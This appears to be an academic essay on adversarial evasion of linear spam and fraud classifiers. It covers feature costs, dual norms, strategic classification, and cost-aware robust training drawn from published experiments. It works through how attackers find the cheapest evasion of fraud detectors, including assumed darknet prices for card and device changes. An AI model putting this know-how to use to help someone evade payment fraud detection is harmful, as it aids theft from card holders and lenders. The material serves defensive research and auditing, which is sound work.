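### The prices hidden in a norm ball

A builder who uses a norm ball has already assumed how hard each feature is to change, usually without meaning to. Suppose a fraud detector uses the payment amount, with a standard deviation of $200, and the age of the account, with a standard deviation of 400 days. If the builder standardises both and allows an ℓ1 change of some radius, a $200 change in the payment uses as much of the budget as a 400-day change in the account's age. But a fraudster can cut a payment by $200 at once by buying something cheaper, while adding 400 days to the account's age means waiting more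 than a year or getting an older account.

Under the uniform budget, each dollar of change uses 1/200 of a unit of budget, and each day uses 1/400. These rates depend on the operator's customers, not on the fraudster. If the card issuer takes on business customers and the standard deviation of payments doubles, the rate per dollar halves, although fraudsters find payments no easier to change than before.

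More elaborate distances can have the same problem. According to *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), research on people who adapt to classifiers usually models the cost of adapting as a Mahalanobis distance. This distance, as usually defined, rescales the data by their variances and correlations, so a change of one standard deviation has the same cost in every direction.

### Weight per unit of cost

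One unit of cost moves feature i by 1/aᵢ and therefore the score by |wᵢ|/aᵢ. The attacker moves the score the most by spending the whole budget on the feature with the largest ratio.

The same result follows from a change of variables. Let uᵢ = aᵢδᵢ, the signed cost of the change to feature i. The total cost is the ℓ1 norm of u, and the effect on the score is the sum of (wᵢ/aᵢ)uᵢ. This is the uniform ℓ1 problem with weights wᵢ/aᵢ, so the dual norm is the largest of these in absolute value, and

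cheapest evasion = g(x) / maxᵢ(|wᵢ|/aᵢ).

The matching norm penalty is a multiple of maxᵢ(|wᵢ|/aᵢ). Because the weighted sum of changes is a norm, Xu and colleagues' theorem applies to this penalty under the same conditions as before.

A builder can train with these costs by multiplying each feature by its cost and then applying an ordinary ℓ∞ penalty. This is Kolcz and Teo's reweighting with the attacker's costs as the scaling factors. It pushes the sizes of the weights towards being proportional to the costs, rather than equal as under the ordinary penalty, so that no feature lets the attacker change the score more per unit of cost than another.

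Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) give the general version in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*. They scale the change by a cost matrix before taking its norm, so the dual norm scales the weights by the inverse. For an ℓ2 budget with a separate cost for each feature, the result is the square root of the sum of (wᵢ/aᵢ)², where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and aᵢ is its cost. Off-diagonal entries in the matrix can make a change to one feature raise or lower the cost of changing another.

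The total cost can also be any non-decreasing function of the weighted size, because the calculation depends only on the largest weighted size the attacker will accept. If a change of size r costs ln(1 + r) and a successful evasion is worth 2, the attacker will go up to r = e² − 1, or about 6.4, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. An auditor who borrows these formulas could misread the matrix, which enters through its square root, so a diagonal entry of 4 means a cost of 2 per unit.

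### How prices change the ranking of two filters

The three-feature filter from the beginning has weights (2, 1, 2) and gives the malicious input (2, 2, 2) a score of 6. Suppose the costs of changing each feature by one unit are (4, 0.5, 2). The ratios of weight to cost are then 0.5, 2 and 1, so the minimum cost of evasion is 6/2 = 3. The attacker achieves this by lowering the second feature by 6 units at 0.5 each. An attacker with a uniform ℓ1 budget would not change this feature, because it has the smallest weight.

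Lowering this feature by 6 units takes it from 2 to −4, or four standard deviations below average, which may be impossible. If it can move by only 2 units, that change removes 2 points at a cost of 1. The attacker then removes the other 4 points by moving the third feature 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit, which brings the total cost to 5. If only the first feature can move, the attacker has to lower it by 3 units at a cost of 4 per unit, for a total cost of 12.

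A second filter, with weights (3, 0.2, 1) and b = −2.4, also gives the input a score of 6. Its ratios are 0.75, 0.4 and 0.5, so the minimum cost of evading it is 6/0.75 = 8.

| Attacker | Filter (2, 1, 2) | Filter (3, 0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform ℓ1 budget | 3 | 2 |
| Prices (4, 0.5, 2) | 3 | 8 |
| Same prices, second feature can move at most 2 units | 5 | 8 |
| Same prices, only the first feature can move | 12 | 8 |

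Under the uniform budget, the second filter ranks worse because its largest weight is larger. With a cost for each feature, it ranks better because that weight is on the feature with the highest cost. The order reverses again in the last row, where the attacker can't change the second and third features. The first filter benefits more from this restriction because it relies more on those features. An auditor therefore needs to know which features an attacker can change at all, as well as the cost of changing them.

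### Caps, one-way changes and values that can't be halved

A single cost per feature can't express some restrictions on real features. If a feature can't change at all, the auditor leaves it out of the maximum. A feature that can change in only one direction needs two costs, one for raising it and one for lowering it, with an infinite cost for the impossible direction. The auditor uses only the cost for the direction that lowers the score.

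Caps limit how far each feature can move. The attacker ranks the features by weight per unit of cost, moves the highest-ranked one to its cap and then starts on the next, as in the example with a total cost of 5. This greedy procedure is exact for continuous features, because shifting any of the cost to a lower-ranked feature would reduce the score less.

It can fail for yes-or-no features. Suppose a message is 6 points above the threshold and triggers three rules that the spammer could avoid:

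| Rule | Points removed | Cost | Points per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1.20 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The greedy attacker avoids A, is still 1 point short, and then avoids B, for a total cost of 9. Avoiding B alone would have cost 5. Finding the lowest-cost set of whole changes is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general. Treating the rules as divisible still gives a useful lower bound. Avoiding all of A and a sixth of B would cost about 4.83, so no real attack can cost less. Lowd and Meek's factor-of-two guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires every change to cost the same.

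Categorical features, such as the country of a purchase, have a separate cost for each switch from one value to another. Developers usually encode the country as a set of yes-or-no features, one for each possible country. A norm ball then counts a switch as two changes and permits impossible inputs, such as a purchase made half in France and half in Spain. The attacker's real problem is again a knapsack problem, with the added constraint that each categorical feature can take only one new value.

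### Which restrictions keep training convex

Worst-case training stays convex under all of these restrictions, as long as the set of changes allowed to the attacker doesn't depend on the weights. For any one change, the altered score is a linear function of w and b, so the hinge loss is convex. The worst-case loss is the maximum of these losses over the set, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. This holds even when the features are binary.

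What differs is how hard the maximum is to compute. With prices alone, it is the formula above. With caps uᵢ and a total budget C, the largest possible reduction in the score is

the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λC + Σᵢ uᵢ·max(0, |wᵢ| − λaᵢ).

Here λ is the reduction in score from the attacker's last unit of cost. In the capped example, C = 5 and λ = 1, which gives 5 + 2·(1 − 0.5) = 6, equal to the score. A standard convex solver can choose λ together with the weights. If the caps depend on the message, each training example needs its own λ. This happens when a spammer can only delete words that are present, as with Globerson and Roweis's deletion attacker.

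When features are binary and have different costs, finding the worst-case attack involves solving a knapsack problem each time. The builder can allow fractional changes, which slightly overstates what the attacker can do but keeps training easy. Another option is constraint generation, which alternates between training the filter on a short list of attacks and adding the worst new attack to the list. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* combines constraint generation with mixed-integer programming to find optimal solutions for two general classes of attacker.

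The training problem is no longer convex if the builder trains against what a rational attacker would actually do. Such an attacker makes no changes when the cost of evasion exceeds its benefit, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the attacker from a large edit to none and make the loss jump. Worst-case training avoids the jump by assuming that the attacker always uses the whole budget.

### What a uniform guarantee is still worth

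A builder who has trained against a uniform ℓ1 budget, or an auditor who has measured only the ℓ1 distance, can convert the result once prices are available. If a filter withstands every change of ℓ1 size below r, it also withstands every attack that costs less than

r × the smallest aᵢ.

Each unit of change costs at least the smallest price, so an attack that costs less than r times that price must have an ℓ1 size below r. For the first filter, this guarantee is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, half the true minimum cost of 3, because the cheapest feature has half the weight of the heaviest ones. The guarantee is exact only when the cheapest feature is also the heaviest.

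The conversion also works for an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ radius, because a change's ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms never exceed its ℓ1 norm. The first filter's ℓ2 distance of 2 guarantees protection up to a cost of 1, and its ℓ∞ distance of 1.2 guarantees protection up to a cost of 0.6. All these guarantees still hold under caps and one-way limits, which only reduce the attacker's options.

The minimum cost of evasion also has an upper bound, which is the cost of the best uniform attack. For the first filter, moving the third feature by 3 units costs 6, so the true minimum lies between 1.5 and 6. For the second filter, it lies between 1 and 8. The first range lies inside the second, so we can't tell from the uniform distances which filter costs more to evade. If any feature that affects the score costs almost nothing to change, the lower bound is nearly zero, however robust the filter looks in the uniform norm.

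### A spam filter that knows the spammer's costs

Researchers in this field modelled costs before they used norm balls. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs and gains. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, who receives a fixed gain if the filter then passes it. The spammer's utility is the gain minus the total cost, so the spammer alters a message only when the lowest-cost way to get it past the filter costs less than the gain.

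Dalvi and colleagues work out this disguise for a naive Bayes filter. The spammer needs the set of changes with the lowest total cost that together move the log-odds far enough to reach the threshold. They show that this problem is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem. They then round the log-odds to whole steps and solve the rounded problem with dynamic programming, which builds the answer up one feature at a time. The amount of computation grows with the number of steps to the threshold times the total number of feature values.

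A quick test makes many of these calculations unnecessary. No disguise is worthwhile if the largest ratio of effect to cost, which is again the weighted dual norm, is below the distance to the threshold divided by the gain. The first toy filter has a largest ratio of 2 and a score of 6, so nobody who gains less than 3 from evasion will attempt it.

To account for disguised spam, the filter then takes each message that looks legitimate, finds the spam messages that a cost-minimising spammer would have turned into it, and adds up their probabilities. Such a spammer stops changing a message as soon as it passes, so disguised spam collects just on the legitimate side of the threshold. The filter therefore assigns messages there a higher probability of being spam than it otherwise would.

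The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer earned 20 for each spam message that got past the filter. Adding words cost 1 per word in one version and 0.1 per character in another. In a third version, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, at a cost of 1 per replacement. The table gives the number of spam messages missed when blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

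| Attack | Ordinary naive Bayes | Filter that anticipates the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Ordinary naive Bayes blocked two legitimate messages in every row. The anticipating filter blocked one in the synonym test and none in the others. The false positive rate was therefore far below the 10% in the Hotmail experiments, and the anticipating filter recovered completely against added words.

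The filter also made this recovery against a spammer who behaved exactly as predicted. It knew the spammer's cost for each feature and the spammer's gain, while the spammer assumed that the filter was still plain naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the players are unlikely to know each other's parameters, and hope that rough guesses will be enough.

Their formula assumes that a rational spammer will disguise blatant spam whenever possible within the spammer's means, so it gives zero probability to such spam arriving undisguised. If that assumption is wrong and a lazy spammer sends the original advertisement unchanged, it would get through. Dalvi and colleagues report a benefit of the same effect, which is that some legitimate messages that used to look like spam now pass. An operator could close the gap by also blocking whatever the ordinary filter flags, but this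 would bring back the old false positives.

They also continued the game for several rounds on Ling-Spam, with both sides retraining, but it never settled. Words that the spammer added in one round came to look like spam, so the spammer dropped them. The words then looked legitimate again and became worth adding. The filter's performance alternated between two levels but stayed well above that of ordinary naive Bayes.

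### Strategic classification and the shifted threshold

A later line of work, strategic classification, studies how people, such as applicants for loans or university places, adapt to a published rule. The designer sets the classifier first, and people then change their features if the benefit exceeds the cost. Honest applicants adapt too, whereas in evasion only malicious inputs change.

Suppose that passing the first toy filter is worth 2 to every sender. Each sender can then lower the score by up to 2 × 2 = 4, the gain times the largest ratio of weight to price. The designer can cancel this by moving the threshold from 0 to −4. A spam message that scores 3 could have passed the old threshold at a cost of 1.5, but now even a sender who spends the full 2 can only lower the score to −1. A legitimate sender whose message scores −1 must now lower it to −4 to pass, at a cost of 1.5.

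*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves this for a one-way ℓ1 cost with a separate weight for each feature. The shifted classifier makes the same decisions on altered inputs as the original made on unaltered ones. Shifting the best ordinary linear classifier also gives the best linear classifier for people who adapt.

Shifting the threshold suits loan applications better than spam filtering, because this result depends on legitimate senders knowing about the new threshold and changing their messages to meet it. Most won't, so the filter will block their messages that score between −4 and 0, and the false positive rate will rise.

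*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) founded this line of work with a different linear cost function. The cost of changing an input x is the net increase in α·x, or zero if α·x does not increase. If two features both have a coefficient of 1, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 has a cost of 0, whereas Lowd and Meek's function would give 6 with the same coefficients.

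Because of this netting, any two inputs at the same level can be changed into each other at no cost. The classifier gains nothing by distinguishing between them, so it may as well use α as its weights. The training data then determine only the threshold, which the algorithm finds by trying each candidate and counting the errors that would remain after everyone has adapted. Under Lowd and Meek's costs, by contrast, the matching penalty pulls the weights towards the feature costs, but the data still influence them.

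The reduction to a single number makes learning easy. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), separable costs like these limit the strategic VC dimension of any class of classifiers to at most 2. The VC dimension measures how many examples a class can label in every possible way, and when it is low, few training examples suffice. Other costs can make the problem much harder. Hardt and colleagues prove that when the cost can be any metric (a symmetric distance in which detours are never shorter), even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard.

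They tested their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site. They used 15 standardised features and deliberately coarse costs. The cost coefficient had magnitude 1 for removing web addresses or phone numbers, because spam earns less without them, and 0.1 for adding words. This still assumes that, within each group, a change of one standard deviation is equally costly for every feature.

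To imitate a builder who misjudges the costs, Hardt and colleagues gave their algorithm a randomly altered α, in one test about 23 degrees away from the true one. They also added to the true cost a squared-distance term that the algorithm didn't know about. They report that the algorithm beat a linear SVM even when spammers adapted only a little. Mixing the SVM's weights into α often improved the balance between accuracy and resistance to evasion, which suggests that weights based on costs alone discard useful evidence.

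*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduces this setting with a method that can learn from the correct mixed cost. On balanced data, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, an ordinary model had 81% accuracy on unaltered data and about 54% once spammers adapted. Training with the correct cost brought accuracy back to about 80% when the squared-distance term had a weight of at least 0.2. These figures don't show how much legitimate content each model blocked.

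### When the prices are wrong

It is still common to assume that the cost is known. The algorithm in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025), for example, has access to the cost. Someone building a spam or fraud filter will usually have estimates at best.

Errors in the estimated feature costs have a mild effect on the calculated cost of evasion. If every true cost is within 20% of its estimate, the minimum cost of evading the first toy filter is between 2.4 and 3.6. A builder who has a range for each feature's cost can use the low end, because lower costs never hurt the attacker.

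The ranking of the two filters is even more robust. Changing the cost of the second or third feature alone never reverses it. The second filter has the higher evasion cost unless the cost of the first feature falls from 4 to below 1.5. An auditor with limited time should therefore check that cost first.

Accuracy can be far more sensitive to errors in the costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different cost matrices, however similar, there is a data distribution on which each cost has a perfect classifier, but every classifier that is perfect under one cost is wrong half of the time under the other. The shifted threshold helps show how this can happen. Suppose the designer believes that senders can lower their scores by 4, but the costs are about 5% lower than estimated, so senders can lower them by 4.2. If all the spam originally scored between 0 and 0.2, all of it now gets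 through.

The theorem describes the worst possible data, but Hardt and colleagues' method tolerated sizeable errors in the costs when tested on real reviews. An auditor can judge how much such errors matter by checking how many inputs score close to the threshold. If few do, a small error in the costs will change few decisions.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose specifying a set of plausible costs and training for the worst one. The set should be wide enough to contain the true cost but no wider than necessary, because their guarantees on how fast training converges weaken as the set grows. Assuming the lowest plausible cost for every feature isn't enough in their setting, where honest people adapt too. If the true costs are higher, honest applicants may be unable to reach the shifted threshold.

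Adaptation by legitimate users also makes the training loss non-convex. Ordinary worst-case training adds the reachable change k‖w‖\* to the hinge loss inside the max, and this still applies to malicious examples. For legitimate examples the change is subtracted, which gives the non-convex loss max(0, 1 − margin − k‖w‖\*). Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld restore convexity by adding a penalty on the same dual norm, because adding k‖w‖\* to a legitimate example's loss turns it into max(k‖w‖\*, 1 − margin), which is convex.

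The cost of changing a feature may also depend on the classifier. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of universities that made admission tests optional. Demand for test preparation fell, as did its price, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In their model, the weights the designer chooses in one period determine a range of possible costs in the next, and the designer prepares for the worst costs in that range.

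In simulations that drew partly on college admissions data, this approach performed somewhat worse in the first period but had a lower total loss over both periods. Some of the improvement came from choosing weights that raised the cost of later manipulation. It is an open question whether fraud works the same way. A detector that puts heavy weight on account age would increase demand for old accounts, which could raise their price at first but lower it later if more sellers enter the market.

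## Measuring a fraud detector against an attacker with a money budget

A fraudster who stands to steal $2,000 can afford to spend more on getting past a detector than one who stands to steal $200. Such differences mostly don't matter when testing a spam filter, because each delivered copy of an advertisement is worth about the same. In payment fraud, the value of an evasion varies by transaction, and an auditor can often determine it from the amount.

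Fraud data also mix different kinds of features. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a $200 payment sent from an Android phone. The usual norms don't provide a sensible measure of the distance between an Android phone and an iPhone. Kireev and colleagues also point out that the change doesn't have to be hard to notice. Research on images usually limits the attacker to changes a person wouldn't see, but a fraudster only needs the altered payment to go through. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, add that human investigators look at only a few suspicious transactions, so getting past the automatic check is usually enough.

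### Fixed budgets and budgets that depend on the gain

Kireev and colleagues measure the attacker's effort in dollars and define two attackers. The cost-bounded attacker has the same budget ε for every input x and succeeds if some altered version x′ passes the detector at a cost c(x, x′) of at most ε.

The utility-bounded attacker cares about profit, like the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game. With a gain of g(x), this attacker goes ahead only if g(x) − c(x, x′) is at least some required profit τ. Provided that the changes don't affect the gain, rearranging gives a budget for each input:

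c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ = ε(x).

If the gain is smaller than the required profit, the budget is zero. For three fraudulent payments, the budgets are:

| Payment | No required profit | Required profit of $50 | Required profit of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | $0 | $0 |
| $200 | $200 | $150 | $0 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,950 | $1,500 |

Demanding more profit makes the attacker weaker. An attacker who insists on a $500 profit won't attempt a $200 payment, even if changes costing a few cents would get it past the detector.

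For a linear detector, the auditor can work out the cheapest evasion of each payment once and compare its cost with any budget of either kind. Suppose a payment scores 1 point above the threshold and the fraudster can change three features. Switching the device type removes 0.4 points for $0.10, switching the email domain removes 0.3 points for $0.20, and switching the card type removes 1.2 points for $20. The first two changes together remove only 0.7 points, so the cheapest evasion is to switch the card type for $20. A fraudster who only wants to break even will spend that on a $200 payment but not on a $15 one. A cost-bounded attacker with $30 would spend it on either payment and lose $5 on the second.

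### Searching for the cheapest changes

Decision trees and neural networks have no such formula, so Kireev and colleagues search a graph instead. Each node is a possible version of the payment, and each edge changes one feature at a price. (*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) models the evasion of phishing detectors similarly.) At each step, their greedy search tries every one-feature change the attacker can afford and picks the one that moves the detector's score furthest toward "legitimate" per dollar. The attacker needs to see the detector's scores but not its weights.

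In the example above, the greedy search makes the two cheap changes first and spends $20.30, although changing the card alone would have been enough. Kireev and colleagues compared the greedy search with a slower one that always finds the cheapest evasion. On payment data, the median greedy attack cost no more than the optimum, the average cost was 1.8 times as high, and a few attacks cost over 100 times as much. In their price list, a card change costs 100 times as much as an email change and 200 times as much as a device change, so these outliers are probably payments for which the search made an unnecessary card change.

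If an attacker can change only three of a linear detector's features, an auditor can find the best attack by checking all eight combinations of features to change. For each feature, the best replacement value is the one that lowers the score most.

### The data and the price list

Kireev and colleagues used three datasets:

- IEEE-CIS contains about 600,000 transactions. The attacker can change the card type, email domain and device type, and gains the transaction amount.
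- HomeCredit contains 300,000 loan applications. The attacker can change 28 of the 33 features and gains the amount of the loan.
- TwitterBot contains over 3,400 accounts, and the detector has to tell bots from people. The attacker gains the number of followers, which in effect values each follower at a dollar.

They attacked logistic regression with an ℓ2 penalty, gradient-boosted decision trees, and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables of mixed features. The prices came partly from black markets and partly from guesses:

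| Change | Assumed price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 | Software makes it easy |
| Email domain | $0.20 | Registering an address takes some manual effort |
| Card type | $20 | Price of a card on darknet markets |
| Phone details in a loan application | $10 | Price of a SIM card on darknet markets |
| Temporary change to official documents | $100 | Estimate |
| Education or family status | $1,000 | Illustrative figure |
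| Credit score from an outside agency | $10,000 per step | Illustrative figure |

The last price is for "piggybacking", in which someone with a good credit record shares it for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that each step costs the same and halves the distance to a perfect score, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. Taking the logarithm of that distance gives a constant price per unit, which shows that a feature's price doesn't have to be linear in its original scale.

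### Logistic regression and the other undefended detectors

The experiments provide less evidence about linear detectors than about the other two kinds. On IEEE-CIS, logistic regression classified only 62% of transactions correctly. The attacker's success rate against it was at least 50 percentage points lower than against TabNet, which the attacker could evade almost every time. Kireev and colleagues plot each detector's rate without giving the number, but they report averages over the three detectors of 45.3% with a $10 budget and 56.6% with a $30 budget. If TabNet's rate was near 100% at $30, logistic regression and boosted trees averaged about 35%. On HomeCredit, logistic regression did no better than guessing, so Kireev and colleagues left it out.

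The average profit from a successful cost-bounded attack on IEEE-CIS ranged from about $10 to $125 depending on the detector, and was highest for TabNet. On HomeCredit it was between $400,000 and $600,000.

The lower success rate against logistic regression doesn't show that the model is safer. The rate counts only inputs the detector originally classified correctly, and a fraud the detector already misses earns money without any attack. It is also hard to tell from the accuracy figures how the detectors would perform in practice. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of fraud in IEEE-CIS at 3.5%, so approving every payment would be 96.5% accurate. Kireev and colleagues presumably balanced the two classes, since guessing scored 50% in their test. They don't report a false positive rate, but a detector that gets 38% of a balanced test wrong would probably block far too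 many honest customers.

On IEEE-CIS, the $1, $3 and $10 budgets are equivalent because each covers a new device type and email domain, which together cost $0.30, but not a new card type. The 45.3% success rate at $10 therefore comes from changes costing at most $0.30. A $30 budget covers all three changes, so removing the limit shouldn't help the attacker further. Kireev and colleagues nevertheless report 68.2% for an unlimited budget, which is hard to explain, especially as wider versions of the search reached only about 56%.

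Requiring the attacker to break even made almost no difference on IEEE-CIS, where the average success rate was 56.2%. This would be expected if most payments are for more than $20.30. On TwitterBot, the average fell from 80.2% with a budget of $1,000 to 21.6% when the attacker had to break even, so most of the evasions that succeeded under the fixed budget would have lost money.

### Training against a money budget

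The greedy search can take thousands of queries per input, which is too slow for training. Kireev and colleagues instead train against a simplified attacker who can make any change inside a weighted ℓ1 ball, with the prices as weights. They use projected gradient descent, which moves each training example a small step in the direction that raises the loss and then returns it to the nearest point within the budget. They repeat this for 20 steps and train the detector on the altered examples. To defend against the utility-bounded attacker, they replace the fixed radius ε with a radius ε(x) that depends on the example.

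With a linear detector, the builder can skip the inner search and use the per-example worst-case loss given earlier, with ε(x) as the radius and the largest ratio of weight to price as the dual norm. If the attacker only wants to break even, a $2,000 fraud can contribute up to ten times as much loss as a $200 one, so it has more influence on training.

Both this loss and the simplified attacker allow impossible changes. A device is either Android or it isn't, but the weighted ball doesn't keep that feature between 0 and 1. If a device change costs $0.10, an attacker with $10 in training can in effect change the device a hundred times. The builder of a linear detector can avoid this by adding the caps described in the previous section. In the IEEE-CIS setting, the $200 and $2,000 frauds would then have the same worst case, because the attacker can afford all three changes in either one.

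Kireev and colleagues compare their defences with the simplest alternative, which is to remove every feature that the attacker can change. A detector without those features is immune to this attacker, at some cost in accuracy:

| | TwitterBot | IEEE-CIS | HomeCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| All changeable features removed | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Guessing | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

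Removing the features lowers performance on TwitterBot by only 0.2 percentage points, so the paper tests no other defence there. The loss is 7 points on IEEE-CIS and 12.4 on HomeCredit, which leaves room for a better defence. The paper lists training settings for TabNet, so the results below are about a neural network and may not carry over to a linear detector.

Training on IEEE-CIS against a fixed budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that it was better to remove the three features the attacker could change. An attacker with $30 can set all three at will, so a detector that must withstand every such change gains nothing by using them. Training with gain-dependent budgets worked when the attacker demanded at least as much profit as the builder had assumed. On HomeCredit, even training against an attacker who wanted a profit of $1 million cut the attack success rate by 40% without affecting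 accuracy.

### Equal protection and unequal gains

A fixed budget assumes that attackers have the same spending limit for every loan, whatever its size. Suppose a builder trains a detector against attacks costing up to $4,000. Someone who applies for $500,000 and wants a profit of $300,000 can spend $200,000, far more than the training allowed for. Someone who applies for $3,000 would lose money by spending $4,000, but the builder has prepared for that attack too.

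On HomeCredit, training with fixed budgets did little to stop profit-seeking attackers. They made a higher average profit against one detector, trained with a budget of $4,000, than against the undefended one. However, this training did reduce their success on IEEE-CIS.

The increase in profit may look worse than it was, because Kireev and colleagues define profit as an average over successful attacks. If attacks worth $100,000 and $500,000 both succeed, the average is $300,000. A defence that stops only the $100,000 attack raises the average to $500,000, although the attackers' total falls. The comparison at equal accuracy is better evidence. Profit-seeking attackers consistently made less against detectors trained with gain-dependent budgets than against those trained with fixed budgets, while neither kind of detector was clearly better against cost-bounded attackers. Kireev and colleagues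 therefore recommend gain-dependent budgets when the builder doesn't know the attacker's objective.

This advice depends on the assumption that the attacker can't change the gain. A real fraudster can try a smaller purchase, or split a $2,000 fraud into ten payments of $200. Kireev and colleagues tested a version of IEEE-CIS in which the attacker could change the amount, with each added dollar costing a dollar. Training with gain-dependent budgets still helped, but training against stronger attackers no longer reliably gave more protection. Some detectors trained against weak attackers withstood the attack better than those trained against strong ones. The test's cost rule also cancels any benefit from stealing more, whereas someone using a stolen card pays nothing extra for a larger purchase.

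They also treat the changeable features as independent, so the attacker can choose a card type without affecting anything else in the record. If a new card also changes the issuing bank or the payment history, the real effect on the score could be larger or smaller than the calculated one.

### Fraud tests without prices

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, had earlier adapted image attacks to fraud detection. They attacked boosted trees trained on 1,000 German loan applications, treating the 300 rejected ones as fraud. At first, none of their attacks worked, because the attack software stopped as soon as the estimated probability of fraud fell below 0.5, while the detector's threshold was 0.192. Operators often set thresholds well below 0.5 because fraud is usually rare. Once the software used the detector's threshold, all the attacks succeeded.

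The same mistake can affect a test of logistic regression. A probability of 0.5 is a log-odds of zero, while the operator's real threshold of 0.192 is a log-odds of about −1.44. An attack that stops at 0.5 therefore leaves the input up to 1.44 log-odds above the real threshold, and the detector looks robust only because the attack stopped too early.

Many of the first successful attacks were impossible in practice. With one method, 87% of the altered values were invalid, such as a yes-or-no feature set to a fraction. Cartella and colleagues corrected these values and blocked changes to fields such as age and credit history. They also had the attacker use a distance measure that penalizes changes to fields investigators are likely to check. With another method, the penalty reduced changes to such fields from 592 to 214. All the attacks still succeeded, but nothing capped the total change,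 so the 100% success rate doesn't show that small changes are enough to evade the detector.

They then sent 44 altered frauds to a fraud detector in production, whose details they kept confidential. It automatically accepted six (13.6%). Unlike Lunghi and colleagues, they treat human attention as a disadvantage for the attacker. The two views are compatible if the attacker first tries to get automatic approval and worries about investigators only when that fails. Kireev and colleagues suggest including the risk of detection by subtracting the expected loss from the gain.

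In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test of a linear detector among the more recent attacks on card-fraud detection. They trained logistic regression on 284,807 European card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent, and then shifted every feature of the detected frauds by 2.2 in the most harmful direction. The detector's recall, the share of frauds it catches, fell from 92% to 56%. Its precision before the attack was 17%, which implies that it blocked about 0.8% of legitimate payments. They also tried 36 of the altered frauds on a random forest, a detector made of many decision trees, and 34 got past it too.

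They report that shifts larger than 2.2 did no further damage. The linear score can't explain this, because it falls by the same amount for every extra unit of shift, so larger shifts should let more frauds pass until all of them do. Rounding may be the cause. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, and if the computer rounds a fraud's probability to exactly 1, the gradient becomes zero and the attack doesn't change that fraud at any budget.

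### Features the attacker doesn't control

There is no plausible way to put a price on the shift of 2.2. It changes the time and the amount, which are in their original units, by 2.2 seconds and 2.2 units of currency. The other 28 features are anonymised mixtures of the original measurements, and a fraudster can't set any of them directly. The drop in recall therefore shows how sensitive the detector is to its inputs, but not how much fraud would get through.

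Zeng and colleagues tested how much an attacker's control over features matters by attacking a neural network on a sample of IEEE-CIS, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on scaled features. The attack ruined the network's ranking of frauds, but none of the records that changed its decision were valid. When the attack corrected invalid categories at every step, an average of 93.7 valid records changed the decision. When it could also alter only features that a fraudster controls, the average fell to 4.3. On loan data from Lending Club, the same two changes raised the average from 3.7 to 2,071 and then to 2,832, probably because borrowers supply many of the details that the network relies on.

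The attackers in the two papers can change different features, so the low figure for IEEE-CIS doesn't contradict Kireev and colleagues, whose attacker evaded TabNet almost every time by changing three features. Zeng and colleagues' budget of 0.1 is too small to change a category. Their attacker can lower the entry for the current card type from 1 to 0.9 and raise another from 0 to 0.1, but the correction step then restores the original card. In the main experiments of Kireev and colleagues, the attacker can't change the amount. Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a stress test, not a model of the attacker's costs. None of their results isolates a linear detector, because they include logistic regression only as part of an ensemble.

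Lunghi and colleagues tested only random forests and neural networks. They divide features into those the fraudster controls, such as the amount, those the fraudster knows but can't change, and those the fraudster doesn't know, such as the card's payment history. On simulated payments, a fraudster who controlled everything got 75% of 4,000 frauds past a random forest. Without control over the customer's and merchant's histories, the rate fell to 28%, not far above the 18% that the forest missed without an attack. Against a neural network, the rate was 89% with full control and 97% without control over the histories, so features the fraudster can't control protect a detector only if it relies on them enough.

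### Guessed prices and uncounted losses

A wrong price matters only if it changes what an attacker can afford. On IEEE-CIS, doubling the price of a new email domain would add 20 cents to an attack and affect almost no payments. If a new card type cost $200 instead of $20, attacks that needed one would become unprofitable on any payment below $200. On HomeCredit, the attacker's gain is more questionable than the prices. Average profits are at least $400,000, so even a $10,000 step in the credit score is a small expense, and the result depends largely on counting the whole loan as income.

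The price of a feature can also depend on what the fraudster already has. In a real payment history described in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), a fraudster whose payment was rejected tried another card on the same device, then changed both the card and the device, and succeeded 120 seconds after the first attempt. If a card costs $20 and a device costs $0.10, trying a new device first would have made more sense. The first card may have stopped working, or the fraudster may already have had several. One history isn't enough to set a price, but it shows that the next attempt may not cost the fraudster the market price.

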